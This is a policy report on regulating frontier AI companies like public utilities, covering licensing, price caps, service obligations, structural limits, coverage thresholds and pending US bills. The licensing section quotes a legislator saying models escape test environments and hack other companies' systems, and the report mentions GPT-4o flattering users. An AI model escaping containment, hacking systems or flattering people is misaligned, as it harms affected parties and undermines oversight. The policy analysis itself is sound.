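# Licensing, Price Caps, Service Obligations and Structural Limits for Frontier AI Companies

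## What the four instruments are and where they come from

Utility-style regulation is continuing, sector-specific regulation of a business on which many others depend. A legislature or commission sets the rules in advance, whereas antitrust law mostly works through lawsuits after the harm. Governments have regulated railways, power companies, telephone networks and banks in this way. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, adds the older examples of blacksmiths, wharves, grain elevators and slaughterhouses. In 2025 and 2026, some scholars and legislators proposed extending the approach to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and usually also sell access to them. Four instruments recur across the regulated industries.

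A licence is permission that a company must obtain before it can lawfully do something. In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a commercial nuclear power plant. To take deposits, a bank needs a charter, which is a licence for the company as a whole. A licence can carry conditions, such as how much capital a bank must hold. It can also expire, and the regulator can revoke it.

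A state commission imposes a price cap when it rules that a power company may charge households at most 16 cents per kilowatt-hour. Regulators call a price a "rate", so "rate cap" means the same thing. Commissions usually set the cap through cost-of-service regulation, in which they add up the company's prudent costs, allow a return on the capital it has invested, and set prices to bring in that total.

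A service obligation is a legal duty to serve customers on fair and equal terms, at a set quality, and not to withdraw the service without approval. Unlike most businesses, a power company may not refuse a customer. According to Rossi (1998), in *The Common Law "Duty to Serve" and Protection of Consumers*, it must connect households in its territory that ask for service, keep the supply reliable, warn people before disconnecting them, and sometimes keep serving those who have not paid in full, even at a loss.

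Structural limits are rules on what a company may own, merge with or invest in, which businesses it may combine, or how it governs itself. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 barred any one firm from both taking deposits and underwriting corporate securities. J.P. Morgan & Co. kept its deposit business, and several of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley, an investment bank. A rule that separates two businesses in the same industry, one of which supplies the other, is called structural separation.

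### How the instruments arose

The duties came first. English common law required innkeepers, ferrymen and carriers to serve everyone at a reasonable charge centuries before any regulatory commission existed. Rossi compares the modern utility to the medieval mill. Villagers needed a mill to make bread, and only the lord of the manor could afford to build one. The manor court therefore required everyone to grind their grain there, and in return the customers had a right to be served.

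Around 1670 the judge Matthew Hale wrote down the principle that American courts later borrowed. The owner of a private wharf could charge whatever customers would agree to, unless it was the only wharf in the port or the only one the king had licensed. In either case the charges had to be "reasonable and moderate". Two centuries later the US Supreme Court split over whether a lack of alternatives, without a government privilege, was enough to justify controlling prices.

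In the 1870s, Midwestern farmers in a movement called the Grange persuaded several state legislatures to cap what railways and grain elevators charged, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *Munn v. State of Illinois*. Munn, who owned an elevator in Chicago, argued that Illinois had taken his property without due process of law. In Munn v. Illinois (1877), the Supreme Court upheld the cap by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Waite wrote that property becomes "clothed with a public interest" when its use affects the community at large. Chicago's elevators stood between the railway tracks and the harbour and charged a toll on the grain that passed through, so Waite treated them like ferries and inns, whose prices governments had long fixed.

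Justice Field argued in dissent that the public has a greater interest in houses than in grain storage, so Waite's reasoning would let a legislature fix every rent in the state. He also noted that the elevators held no privilege from the government, unlike the ferries and turnpikes in the older cases. AI companies hold no franchise either, so anyone who proposes to cap their prices is siding with Waite.

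In 1890 the Court made judges responsible for reviewing whether state-set rates were reasonable, which in the view of Gillman and colleagues practically overruled Munn. But in 1934, in Nebbia v. New York, the Court upheld a state-fixed price for milk and dropped the idea that states could control prices only in a closed class of businesses. The main remaining constitutional limit is that a regulator may not set a price so low that it confiscates the investors' property.

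Railways crossed state lines, and in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate interstate traffic. Congress responded with the Interstate Commerce Act, which made railways the first industry under federal regulation. The text, in the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, could still serve as a template for regulation. It required all charges to be "reasonable and just". A railway could not give one shipper a better price than another for the same service. According to Rossi, Standard Oil had demanded a rate of ten cents a barrel where others were to pay thirty-five. Railways also had to publish their prices and give ten days' notice before raising them, and competing lines could not pool their freight or earnings. A five-member commission administered the Act. No more than three members could belong to the same party, and none could own railway shares.

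It worked poorly at first. One reason, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Interstate Commerce Act*, was that the law let the commission set aside an unjust rate but not replace it. Congress gave the commission that power only in 1906.

Electricity companies competed briefly and wastefully before the states began to regulate them. Cities commonly gave a franchise to every company that asked, and the companies strung duplicate wires through the same affluent downtown districts until they failed or merged, according to *Utility Regulation Should not Be Characterized as a “Regulatory Compact”* (Peskoe, 2016). In 1907 Wisconsin and New York became the first states to regulate electricity prices under state law, and by 1922 thirty-seven states had commissions that did so. Wisconsin's statute already combined three of the instruments by giving each utility a permit with no end date that remained valid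 as long as the company provided adequate service at reasonable rates.

The large structural limits date from the Depression. By the 1920s, holding companies had stacked utilities into pyramids that pushed risk onto small investors and escaped regulation by state commissions. The biggest went bankrupt, and in 1935 Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act, which broke up the pyramids. Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026) tells this history and notes that the New Deal also gave a federal commission power over interstate electricity sales. Glass-Steagall had separated commercial from investment banking in 1933, and the Communications Act of 1934 put interstate telephone service under a separate federal commission.

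Starting in the 1970s, Congress and the agencies dismantled much of this. They freed airlines from price and route controls after 1978 and railways from most of their controls after 1980. A 1978 statute required power companies to buy electricity from independent generators, and in 1996 the federal energy regulator ordered them to open their transmission lines to competitors. About half the states restructured their electricity markets. Congress opened local telephone service to competition in 1996 and repealed the core of Glass-Steagall in 1999.

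But deregulation left some of the four instruments in place. In restructured electricity markets, regulators stopped controlling prices for generation, where several firms could compete, but kept controlling them for the wires, where competition was not possible. The owners of the wires also became obliged to carry their rivals' power.

### The regulatory bargain and natural monopoly

Regulators often describe the arrangement as a bargain, or compact, in which a company gets a protected position in exchange for controlled prices and a duty to serve. According to NARUC's *History of Utility Regulation and Regulatory Agencies*, a primer from the association of US state commissions, the company must serve all who apply, on equal terms, safely and at a just price. In return, it may charge a reasonable price, is protected from competition, and can take the land it needs if it compensates the owners.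 In a 1792 case that Rossi retells, an English court applied much the same logic to a ferry on the Humber. The ferryman had no duty to carry anyone to a landing two miles from his own, so he had no right to stop a rival from going there.

Utility companies wanted state regulation. Samuel Insull, the utility magnate who campaigned for state commissions, said in 1913 that regulation brought "one great advantage", which was protection. A secure monopoly could borrow cheaply. State regulation also headed off a movement for city-owned power, and Phenomenal World treats this as the industry's main motive.

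The word "bargain" can mislead, however. Peskoe searched commission orders and court decisions and found no use of the phrase "regulatory compact" before 1982, when Massachusetts regulators used it while deciding how much of the cost of a cancelled nuclear plant customers should pay. Utilities then used it to argue against competition, and for compensation where competition came anyway. By his account, no court or commission has held that the compact entitles a utility to anything. A utility's rights come from statutes, which legislatures can amend. A drafter who applies the idea to AI would do well to specify what the company receives in return, if anything, and for how long.

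The economic case for protecting a monopoly rests on the idea of natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. For example, a town's power plant and wires might cost $90 million a year however much electricity flows through them, with fuel adding 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. One company selling a billion kilowatt-hours a year would have an average cost of 9 + 3 = 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. If two companies split those sales equally and each had its own plant and wires, the average cost of each would be 18 + 3 = 21 cents. In general, the average cost is F/Q + c, where F is the fixed cost, Q is the quantity sold and c is the cost of one more unit, so it falls as Q grows.

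In the same example, the monopolist needs a price regulator because it could charge 20 cents with little fear of competition. A newcomer that won half the town would need 21 cents to break even. But if the regulator forced the price down to the 3 cents of fuel, the company would fall $90 million short every year. The regulator therefore aims for 12 cents, counting a fair return on capital as part of the $90 million. Costs do not fall forever. For American power companies, they stopped falling in the 1970s, when productivity stopped growing and fuel and interest costs jumped, and the push for competition followed.

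### The layers of the AI industry

An AI service reaches its user through four layers. The bottom layer is specialised chips, designed by companies such as Nvidia. Cloud companies fill data centres with these chips and rent out the computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held nearly two-thirds of that market worldwide, according to *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025). Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use the computing power to build AI models. Applications then make the models available to people as chatbots and coding tools, or inside the search engines, browsers and voice assistants listed in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026).

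Companies operate in more than one layer. Amazon rents out computing power, develops its own Nova models and offers AI models through a service called Bedrock (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*). Google is active in all four layers. Anthropic began with models and is moving into lower layers, with plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing and set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A rule for "AI companies" therefore needs to specify which layer it covers. For instance, the split reported in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) would separate the cloud layer from the model layer.

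Model developers pay for two kinds of computing. Training, which produces the model, can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the developer pays for it before selling anything. Inference, which is running the model, takes computing power each time someone sends a request. Developers measure it in tokens, units of text of about three-quarters of an English word. If a hypothetical model costs $1 billion to train and $2 per million tokens to run, the average cost is $12 per million tokens when the developer sells 100 trillion tokens and $4 when it sells 500 trillion.

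Average cost falls with use, as it does for a power company, but wires last for decades, while a newer model may displace this one within a year, and the company must then pay for training again. Falling average cost does not by itself settle whether AI companies fit the utility pattern. Anthropic had $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026 against revenue of $16.286 billion, or about 55 cents per dollar of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A price regulator would want to know how much of that expense went on training and how much on serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out another contrast with the power company: Anthropic has committed to years of spending with its cloud suppliers, while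 its own customers can leave at any time.

"Cap" and "limit" have other meanings in the AI business. A developer that lets subscribers send only so many messages in a few hours has set a usage limit. Programmers call this a rate limit, which is easily confused with a regulator's rate cap. A usage limit restricts customers, often to ration scarce computing power, while a price cap restricts only what the company charges. Other proposals would limit how fast AI capabilities may grow. In 2026 these were called "pacing the frontier", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic will not adopt such pacing unless the whole industry does. Pacing would restrict model development and might be a condition of a licence, but a company could comply fully and still charge whatever it liked.

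AI is now compared to utilities partly because the industry makes the comparison itself. In March 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described "a future where intelligence is a utility, like electricity or water", with people buying it from the company on a meter, as Gizmodo reported in *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*. That October Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, released a framework that would require AI companies to have a public charter to operate, modeled on the charters of national banks.

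## Deciding which companies and services to cover

Jayapal's charter proposal sets its threshold at a company valuation of $1 billion. A single threshold is easy to apply, but each of the four instruments addresses a different problem, and a company can have one problem without the others. A drafter should decide which facts would justify each instrument before debating the threshold.

### Four problems and their triggers

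A licence is worth requiring when a company's work could badly hurt people who have no dealings with it. Customers can turn down a high price, but someone who falls ill from an engineered virus had no contract with the developer whose model helped to design it. A lawsuit afterwards does little for victims if the damage exceeds everything the developer owns. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was aimed at harm on this scale. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the bill's target as outcomes that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

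A price cap addresses only lasting market power. A contested utility rate case often takes most of a year, so if a rival can match a product within six months, the cap comes too late. A cap also doesn't make a dangerous model any safer, and the lower price probably brings it more users.

A service obligation addresses customers' dependence on a supplier. A customer is dependent when switching suppliers would take longer than the notice its current supplier gives before ending service. This can happen even when a dozen suppliers compete for new business, because the customer has built its systems around the one it chose.

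A structural limit addresses conflicts of interest between layers. A cloud company that also develops models gains when the rival developers among its customers do badly. It can hurt these rivals without overcharging them by making them wait for chips, which a price cap would not prevent.

In older industries, these problems often occur separately. A nuclear plant in a restructured electricity market needs a licence but sells power at the market price, while the owner of the local wires has capped prices and a duty to serve. Congress separated deposit-taking from underwriting in 1933, when thousands of American banks were competing.

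The four instruments also apply to different things, so whether Google is covered can depend on the instrument. A safety licence can cover a whole company, while a price cap applies to one service in one market, such as access to a coding model for business customers. A service obligation also applies to a particular service, one that people depend on. A structural limit has to cover the entire corporate group, including its minority stakes in other firms.

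### Are frontier models a public utility?

Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt, gives criteria for a public utility, though he describes the historical test as one of family resemblance and not a checklist. Utilities tend to be inputs into many other activities. They tend to be services, not goods. And competition works poorly among them, for at least one of four reasons:

- One or a few firms can efficiently serve the entire demand (natural monopoly or oligopoly).
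- The service becomes more valuable as more people use it (network effects).
- A firm has an effective monopoly over some users, or at the point of sale, or because switching is costly (functional monopoly).
- Firms in the same layer have to connect with each other, as postal services do across borders.

Frontier models are inputs because the applications in the layer above run on them. Whether they are also services depends on how the developer distributes them. A closed model's customers buy answers as they need them and cannot stockpile them, which Sitaraman thinks is what gives a provider its power. An open-weight model is closer to a good, because the developer cannot take it back once a company has downloaded it.

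Interconnection is the weakest fit, since someone using ChatGPT doesn't need to reach someone using Claude. Functional monopoly fits some customers well. Windsurf, a coding assistant, offered its users Anthropic's Claude model until Anthropic cut off its access, after reports that OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf. This happened even though several companies were selling capable models at the time. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI* uses the episode to argue for equal treatment of customers.

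Natural monopoly and network effects are harder to judge, and most of the scholarly debate is about them. If frontier models met all of Sitaraman's criteria, that would support rules on prices and service, but not licensing for safety, because none of the criteria concerns danger to outsiders. Similarly, evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon does not show whether its developer overcharges.

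### The natural monopoly argument

Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, made the best-known case that AI tends towards monopoly. He wrote before ChatGPT and had machine-learning applications in general in mind. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, restate his reasoning before disputing it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy. For ordinary software this matters little, because writing it is still cheap compared with building a power grid, so a second firm wastes little by writing its own.
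2. Machine learning adds the large fixed cost of training, so the average cost keeps falling as use grows.
3. The first application in a market also collects recent data from real customers before anyone else. The data improve the product, and the better product draws more customers.
4. One provider can therefore serve the market more cheaply than two, and perhaps better, and the market will drift towards a single provider.

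Narechania concludes that machine learning might need rate and service regulation, as railways and telephone networks did. He worries less about high prices than most people who make this kind of argument. His examples of harm are intrusive data collection and "algorithmic redlining", automated discrimination against particular groups.

Economists state the cost condition as C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of producing a given quantity. Goldstein and Salib reply that the fixed cost matters only relative to the size of the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at about $1 billion, the cost of serving ChatGPT's users at perhaps $5 billion a year, and OpenAI's 2025 revenue at over $13 billion. At those figures, one developer could serve everyone for $6 billion, while two developers, each training its own model, would need $7 billion, or 17 per cent more. In the power company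 example above, a second company raised the cost of serving the town by 75 per cent.

AI still meets the formal condition on these numbers, but only just, and buyers might be willing to pay 17 per cent more to have a choice. But the $1 billion leaves out failed runs, experiments and researchers' pay, which a second developer would have to duplicate and which recur with every new generation. If these brought the fixed cost to $10 billion a year, one developer would need $15 billion and two would need $25 billion between them, which is 67 per cent more and close to the figure for the power company. Developers' accounts could settle this if they separated the cost of research from the cost of serving customers.

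Formal definitions may also be the wrong basis for deciding what to cover. McNish (2026) complains that natural monopoly has become "a unicorn", easy to describe and never found, and proposes a looser five-part test.

Goldstein and Salib put more weight on what they call fast following. GPT-4 was the best model of 2023 and cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure excludes research costs. Goldstein and Salib accept this but reply that OpenAI's figure does too, and that anyone can now copy DeepSeek's method.

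They give two reasons why followers will stay close. One is that better techniques halve the cost of training a model of a given quality about every eight months. But this alone doesn't help a follower much, because a model that cost $1 billion would still cost about $590 million to match six months later, and $350 million after a year.

The other reason, which matters more, is that capability rises slowly with training compute, following a power law. If a model's error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is now the computing power used for training, a follower that uses a tenth as much has an error only 12 per cent higher. Goldstein and Salib infer that a leader can charge monopoly prices only for the few things that free models cannot yet do, and only for a while.

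How reassuring this is depends on how many buyers will accept a model that trails the leader. By March 2026 OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $25 billion, even though companies could download capable models for free. Many customers evidently pay for the most advanced models, or for the brand and convenience. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) warned in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that open-source development may be only an imperfect substitute for other competition.

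The data loop looks weaker than it did in 2022. Developers used to improve models mainly by training them on more human writing. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the developer's software strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. This depends more on well-designed problems than on customers. Training too much on what users like can also make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o flatter people. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026) also concludes that competition authorities have overstated the risk that data creates monopolies.

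Goldstein and Salib allow for an exception. A model might have to watch real electricians at work to learn their job, and then access to people would matter again. This exception could grow as AI companies sell more agents that carry out long tasks inside customers' businesses.

### How much competition there is

Only a few companies build the most advanced models. Goldstein and Salib count OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and possibly xAI. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who define the frontier more loosely, put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. The market does not look like an entrenched monopoly, because each of the four companies on the shorter list has had a plausible claim to the best model at some point in the past two or three years, and prices for a given level of quality have fallen steeply.

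OpenAI is a very large competitor, with 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. But in 2017 Google looked like the obvious future monopolist, because it had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had the money and the data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. Joining the leaders is therefore possible, but it has become extremely expensive. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single funding round, and OpenAI raised $110 billion.

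Goldstein and Salib estimate that open-weight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, are about six months behind the leaders, based partly on reporting from 2024. The length of this lag matters more for a price cap than the number of companies does, so a regulator would want to measure it continuously. It would also want to measure the lag separately for each use, because free models might be good enough for some tasks, such as summarising documents, and very poor at others.

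Switching between providers is easy for some customers and hard for others. A person can pay for both ChatGPT and Claude and move between them during the day. Goldstein and Salib expect many people to do so because the products differ in character. A hospital that has tested one model in its records system for a year cannot switch as easily. A service obligation depends on this difference, which an average switching rate would not show.

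Chips and cloud computing are more concentrated than models, as Goldstein and Salib concede. The LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* points to ASML, a Dutch firm and the only maker of the lithography machines needed for advanced chips. In chip design, AMD, Intel and Google are trying to take business from Nvidia, whose margins remain high.

*Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Ramzanali, 2025) gives Amazon 29 per cent of cloud revenues, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent, and compares this with banking and air travel. Antitrust agencies usually measure concentration by adding the squares of the market shares, and these three companies contribute 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410 points. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800 points. The smaller cloud companies would add to the total, but probably not enough to reach 1,800.

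The better reason to worry about the cloud is conflict of interest. According to Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing*, the Federal Trade Commission found that the large cloud companies gave firms they had invested in priority over smaller start-ups for scarce chips. In his talk *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (2025), Ramzanali also points to exclusivity agreements that keep newcomers out. This evidence supports a structural limit, or a duty to treat customers equally, even if cloud prices turn out to be reasonable.

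### Where to draw the line

Most proposals start from a measure of size or power, and each measure makes mistakes in both directions.

| Measure | Covers by mistake | Misses by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Ordinary developers, as computing gets cheaper | Small models that reason for a long time, or work in large teams |
| Capability tests | Models that score well on a test but do little harm in practice | Developers that avoid testing, and dangers nobody has a test for |
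| Research spending | Big spenders whose models lag | Cheap followers |
| Revenue | Popular applications built on someone else's model | Developers that keep a powerful model for their own use |
| Valuation | Fashionable start-ups with no model of their own | Divisions of larger companies, which have no separate valuation |

Training compute has been the most popular criterion. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations, and a later amendment added a training cost of at least $100 million so that the law would not cover ordinary developers as computing became cheaper. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, whose performance improved with more computation on each question as well as with training. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered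 it.

They also show how hard it is to count the operations. A legislature would have to decide whether to count the operations a model uses to write training data for another model, runs that crash and restart, and learning that continues after release. A covered model might even invent a method that lets its developer train the next one below the threshold. A legislature can answer all of these questions, but each of the fifty states could answer them differently, and developers would have a reason to stay just under each threshold.

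Capability tests seem more direct because they measure the danger itself, but researchers still disagree about which behaviours are dangerous and how to measure them. These behaviours may also appear during training, before anyone can test for them properly. If finding a dangerous capability brings a company under regulation, the company also has an incentive not to look for one.

Regulators could instead target the uses of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn against this, citing a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write one, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. Users are also badly placed to deal with a model that deceives them.

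### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose covering the company. In their draft wording, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. Anthropic would very likely be far above it, judging by its computing bill.

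Much of their case rests on dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might also own a highly capable agent that knows nothing about pathogens and a weaker model that knows a lot about them. Neither is especially dangerous alone, so both would pass under a rule that assessed models one at a time.

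A rule about models also needs a definition of a new model, which is awkward when developers constantly adjust existing ones. A rule about companies can instead require a report every few months on any dangerous capabilities the company has found, and another before any decision likely to add serious risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where regulators supervise the bank itself because it can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Regulators can approve a drug once, by contrast, because the pill does not change after it leaves the factory.

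Companies could try to avoid coverage by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways of treating firms under common control as one, and the splitting would be hard to hide because so few companies are candidates for coverage.

Low-cost developers that quickly catch up with the leaders pose a harder problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach will not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many small developers, and that they have no very good answer. The closer the followers are, the weaker the case for capping the leaders' prices, and the less protection comes from licensing only the leaders. Anyone who argues that competition from DeepSeek makes price regulation unnecessary ought to explain how that competition affects safety regulation.

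A mixed trigger may be a sensible starting point. A law could cover any company that has trained at least one model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and then regulate all of that company's risky activities. The law would still miss some companies, but it would not have to treat each model separately.

All of this concerns danger, so it bears on the licence. For price caps, service obligations and structural limits, size is useful mainly as a minimum below which a rule's burden outweighs its benefit. To find out whether customers are trapped, the regulator has to look at the market, because research spending does not show that.

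### Three invented companies

Suppose a company called Kestrel spends $3 billion a year on research and sells one of the best general-purpose models. In tests, the model gives a beginner real help with making a pathogen. Two rivals sell models that are about as good. Most customers can move to one of them within two weeks, and Kestrel gives thirty days' notice before withdrawing anything. It owns no data centres and no applications. Kestrel needs a licence, but there is no good case for price caps, service obligations or structural limits.

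Tally, which spends $40 million a year, has adapted an old open-weight model to handle hospital records, and most hospitals in the country use its system. A hospital needs eighteen months to replace the system, but the contracts let Tally leave with ninety days' notice, so a service obligation is justified. The case for a price cap is less clear. Four companies compete for hospitals choosing a system for the first time, but hospitals that already use Tally can't switch quickly, and a cap on renewal prices alone would protect them. Licensing Tally as a frontier developer would achieve nothing, since anyone can download the underlying model.

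Basalt rents out computing power but develops no models. It has nearly half the market in its region and owns 30 per cent of one of Kestrel's rivals. That stake gives it a conflict of interest, so a structural limit fits. Its customers also depend on it and have few alternatives, because a developer needs a year to move its work elsewhere and a competitor needs three years to build a data centre. This supports a service obligation and probably a price cap.

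A threshold of $1 billion in research spending would cover Kestrel but not Tally, which is right for a licence but wrong for a service obligation. If each of the three companies were worth more than $1 billion, a valuation threshold at that level would cover them all, and a law that used it to require safety licences would burden two companies that pose no special danger.

The answers also change when a company or its market changes. If Kestrel bought one rival and the other fell behind, with no open-weight model close, there would be a case for a price cap even though Kestrel's model had not changed. If Kestrel launched a coding assistant that competed with its own customers, it would have a conflict of interest like Basalt's. Coverage therefore needs regular review, and a company should be able to drop out of it. Goldstein and Salib quote an economics textbook by Viscusi and colleagues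 on how regulation often continues after the natural monopoly has ended.

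## Writing the licence

Kestrel, the invented company whose model helped a beginner make a pathogen, needs a licence. The licence requirement means Kestrel has to wait for approval before releasing its model. Otherwise, it could release the model unless somebody stopped it.

Proposals for licensing predate the current bills. In 2023 OpenAI supported licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an independent body to issue them. Support then faded, and state legislators turned to safety plans that developers write and publish. Hawley and Blumenthal's later bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have made developers submit to a federal testing programme whose first purpose was to collect evidence. The bill's text on congress.wiki leaves licensing to a later plan, which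 would recommend requirements based on the test results.

By December 2026 Congress had stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would create true licensing, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

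A fourth bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act, goes further. Sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, it would require a permit even to work on "advanced" AI, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. A new Cabinet-level department would issue the permits. The bill would also pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

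Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

| Scheme | What the developer must wait for | Who looks inside the company | What the government can do |
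|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Private verifiers | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Tests before internal use and before release | Government evaluators | Block a release, order an emergency halt, limit capability growth |
| FRONTIER Act | No general approval | Private verifiers | Block dangerous models |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | A permit to work on "advanced" AI | The new department | Refuse a permit, seek prison sentences |
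| Amodei's plan | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Outside testers and evaluators inside labs | Block risky training |

### What needs permission

A legislature can license the company, a training run, internal use of a model, or its public release. Banking law licenses the company. Nuclear law has traditionally required a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to run it. Drug law also requires two permissions, one to try a drug on people and another to sell it.

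Release is the easiest event to define, and the MONITOR Act uses it. But some harm can happen before release. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, complains that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for more examination of models both before companies use them internally and before they sell them.

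Drug regulators learned this from thalidomide. The US government never approved the sedative, which caused severe birth defects. But the American distributor gave it to more than a thousand doctors for "investigational" use, and they gave it to some 20,000 patients. In 1962 Congress put such trials under federal control.

Internal use is harder to define, because a developer's engineers try out unfinished versions all day. The law might count a model as in internal use when it can act on the company's network without a person approving each step, or when it starts doing AI research. Under Amodei's trigger, which is narrower still, Kestrel could let a new model answer staff questions immediately but would have to wait before using it to build a successor.

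A regulator has the least information when issuing a training permit, the earliest of the permits, because nobody can say exactly what a model will do before it is trained. The regulator can therefore judge only the precautions, such as protection against theft and a plan for testing during training. Nuclear regulators handled a similar problem by accepting a preliminary safety analysis for the construction permit and requiring a final one for the operating licence. The Ban Superintelligence Act would let the secretary of the new department decide which AI counts as "advanced" and change the threshold over time. This keeps the law from going out of date, but it lets one official decide which companies need a permit. A drafter could require the secretary to publish evidence for each change and give companies a chance to respond.

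The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that a government would have to police more and more people as training gets cheaper, and that the worst actors would ignore the law anyway. They would rather strengthen what attackers target, such as software and public-health systems. They also warn that licences would concentrate the industry, leaving many products dependent on a few models with the same flaws.

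Goldstein and Salib estimate that training costs halve about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $100 million to match in about 27 months. A licence that covers only billion-dollar developers would therefore keep an equally capable model from a group with $100 million to spend for about that long. If an open-weight developer publishes such a model six months from now, the delay is only six months.

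Narayanan and Kapoor are right that licensing cannot keep a capability scarce for long. But a delay can still be valuable if people use it to prepare defences. Software companies can fix the holes that a new model finds, and sellers of synthetic DNA can tighten their checks on customers. The case for a licence is weakest where defences would take years to build and a free copy is months away.

Foreign developers raise the same difficulty. Congress can require a licence before a Chinese company sells its model to Americans, and before an American cloud company hosts it. Congress has much less control over someone who downloads the model's weights (its trained parameters) and runs them at home. The concentration argument is easier to answer, since a threshold of $1 billion in research spending exempts small developers.

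### What the applicant must show

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks for "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of the public. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires substantial evidence that a drug works, and weighs its benefits against its risks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, looks at an applicant's capital, managers and business plan.

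The drug standard is a poor fit for a general-purpose model, which has thousands of uses whose benefits no regulator could add up. Customers can judge those benefits for themselves. The nuclear standard is more useful for the model, and the bank standard is more useful for the company.

For Kestrel, the model standard might require evidence that a beginner using the model, with its safeguards on, is not much more likely to make a pathogen than a beginner using what is already available. The law should define that baseline as what was available on a fixed date. Otherwise, each new model could be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass, and ten approvals could add up to a large increase in danger that no reviewer approved. The company standard could cover security against theft, the record of past incidents and whether anyone on the staff has authority to stop a release.

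A serious objection to any such standard is that the tests are weak. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that favours private verifiers, concedes that experts can learn a lot by attacking a model but cannot say when they have tested it enough to call it safe.

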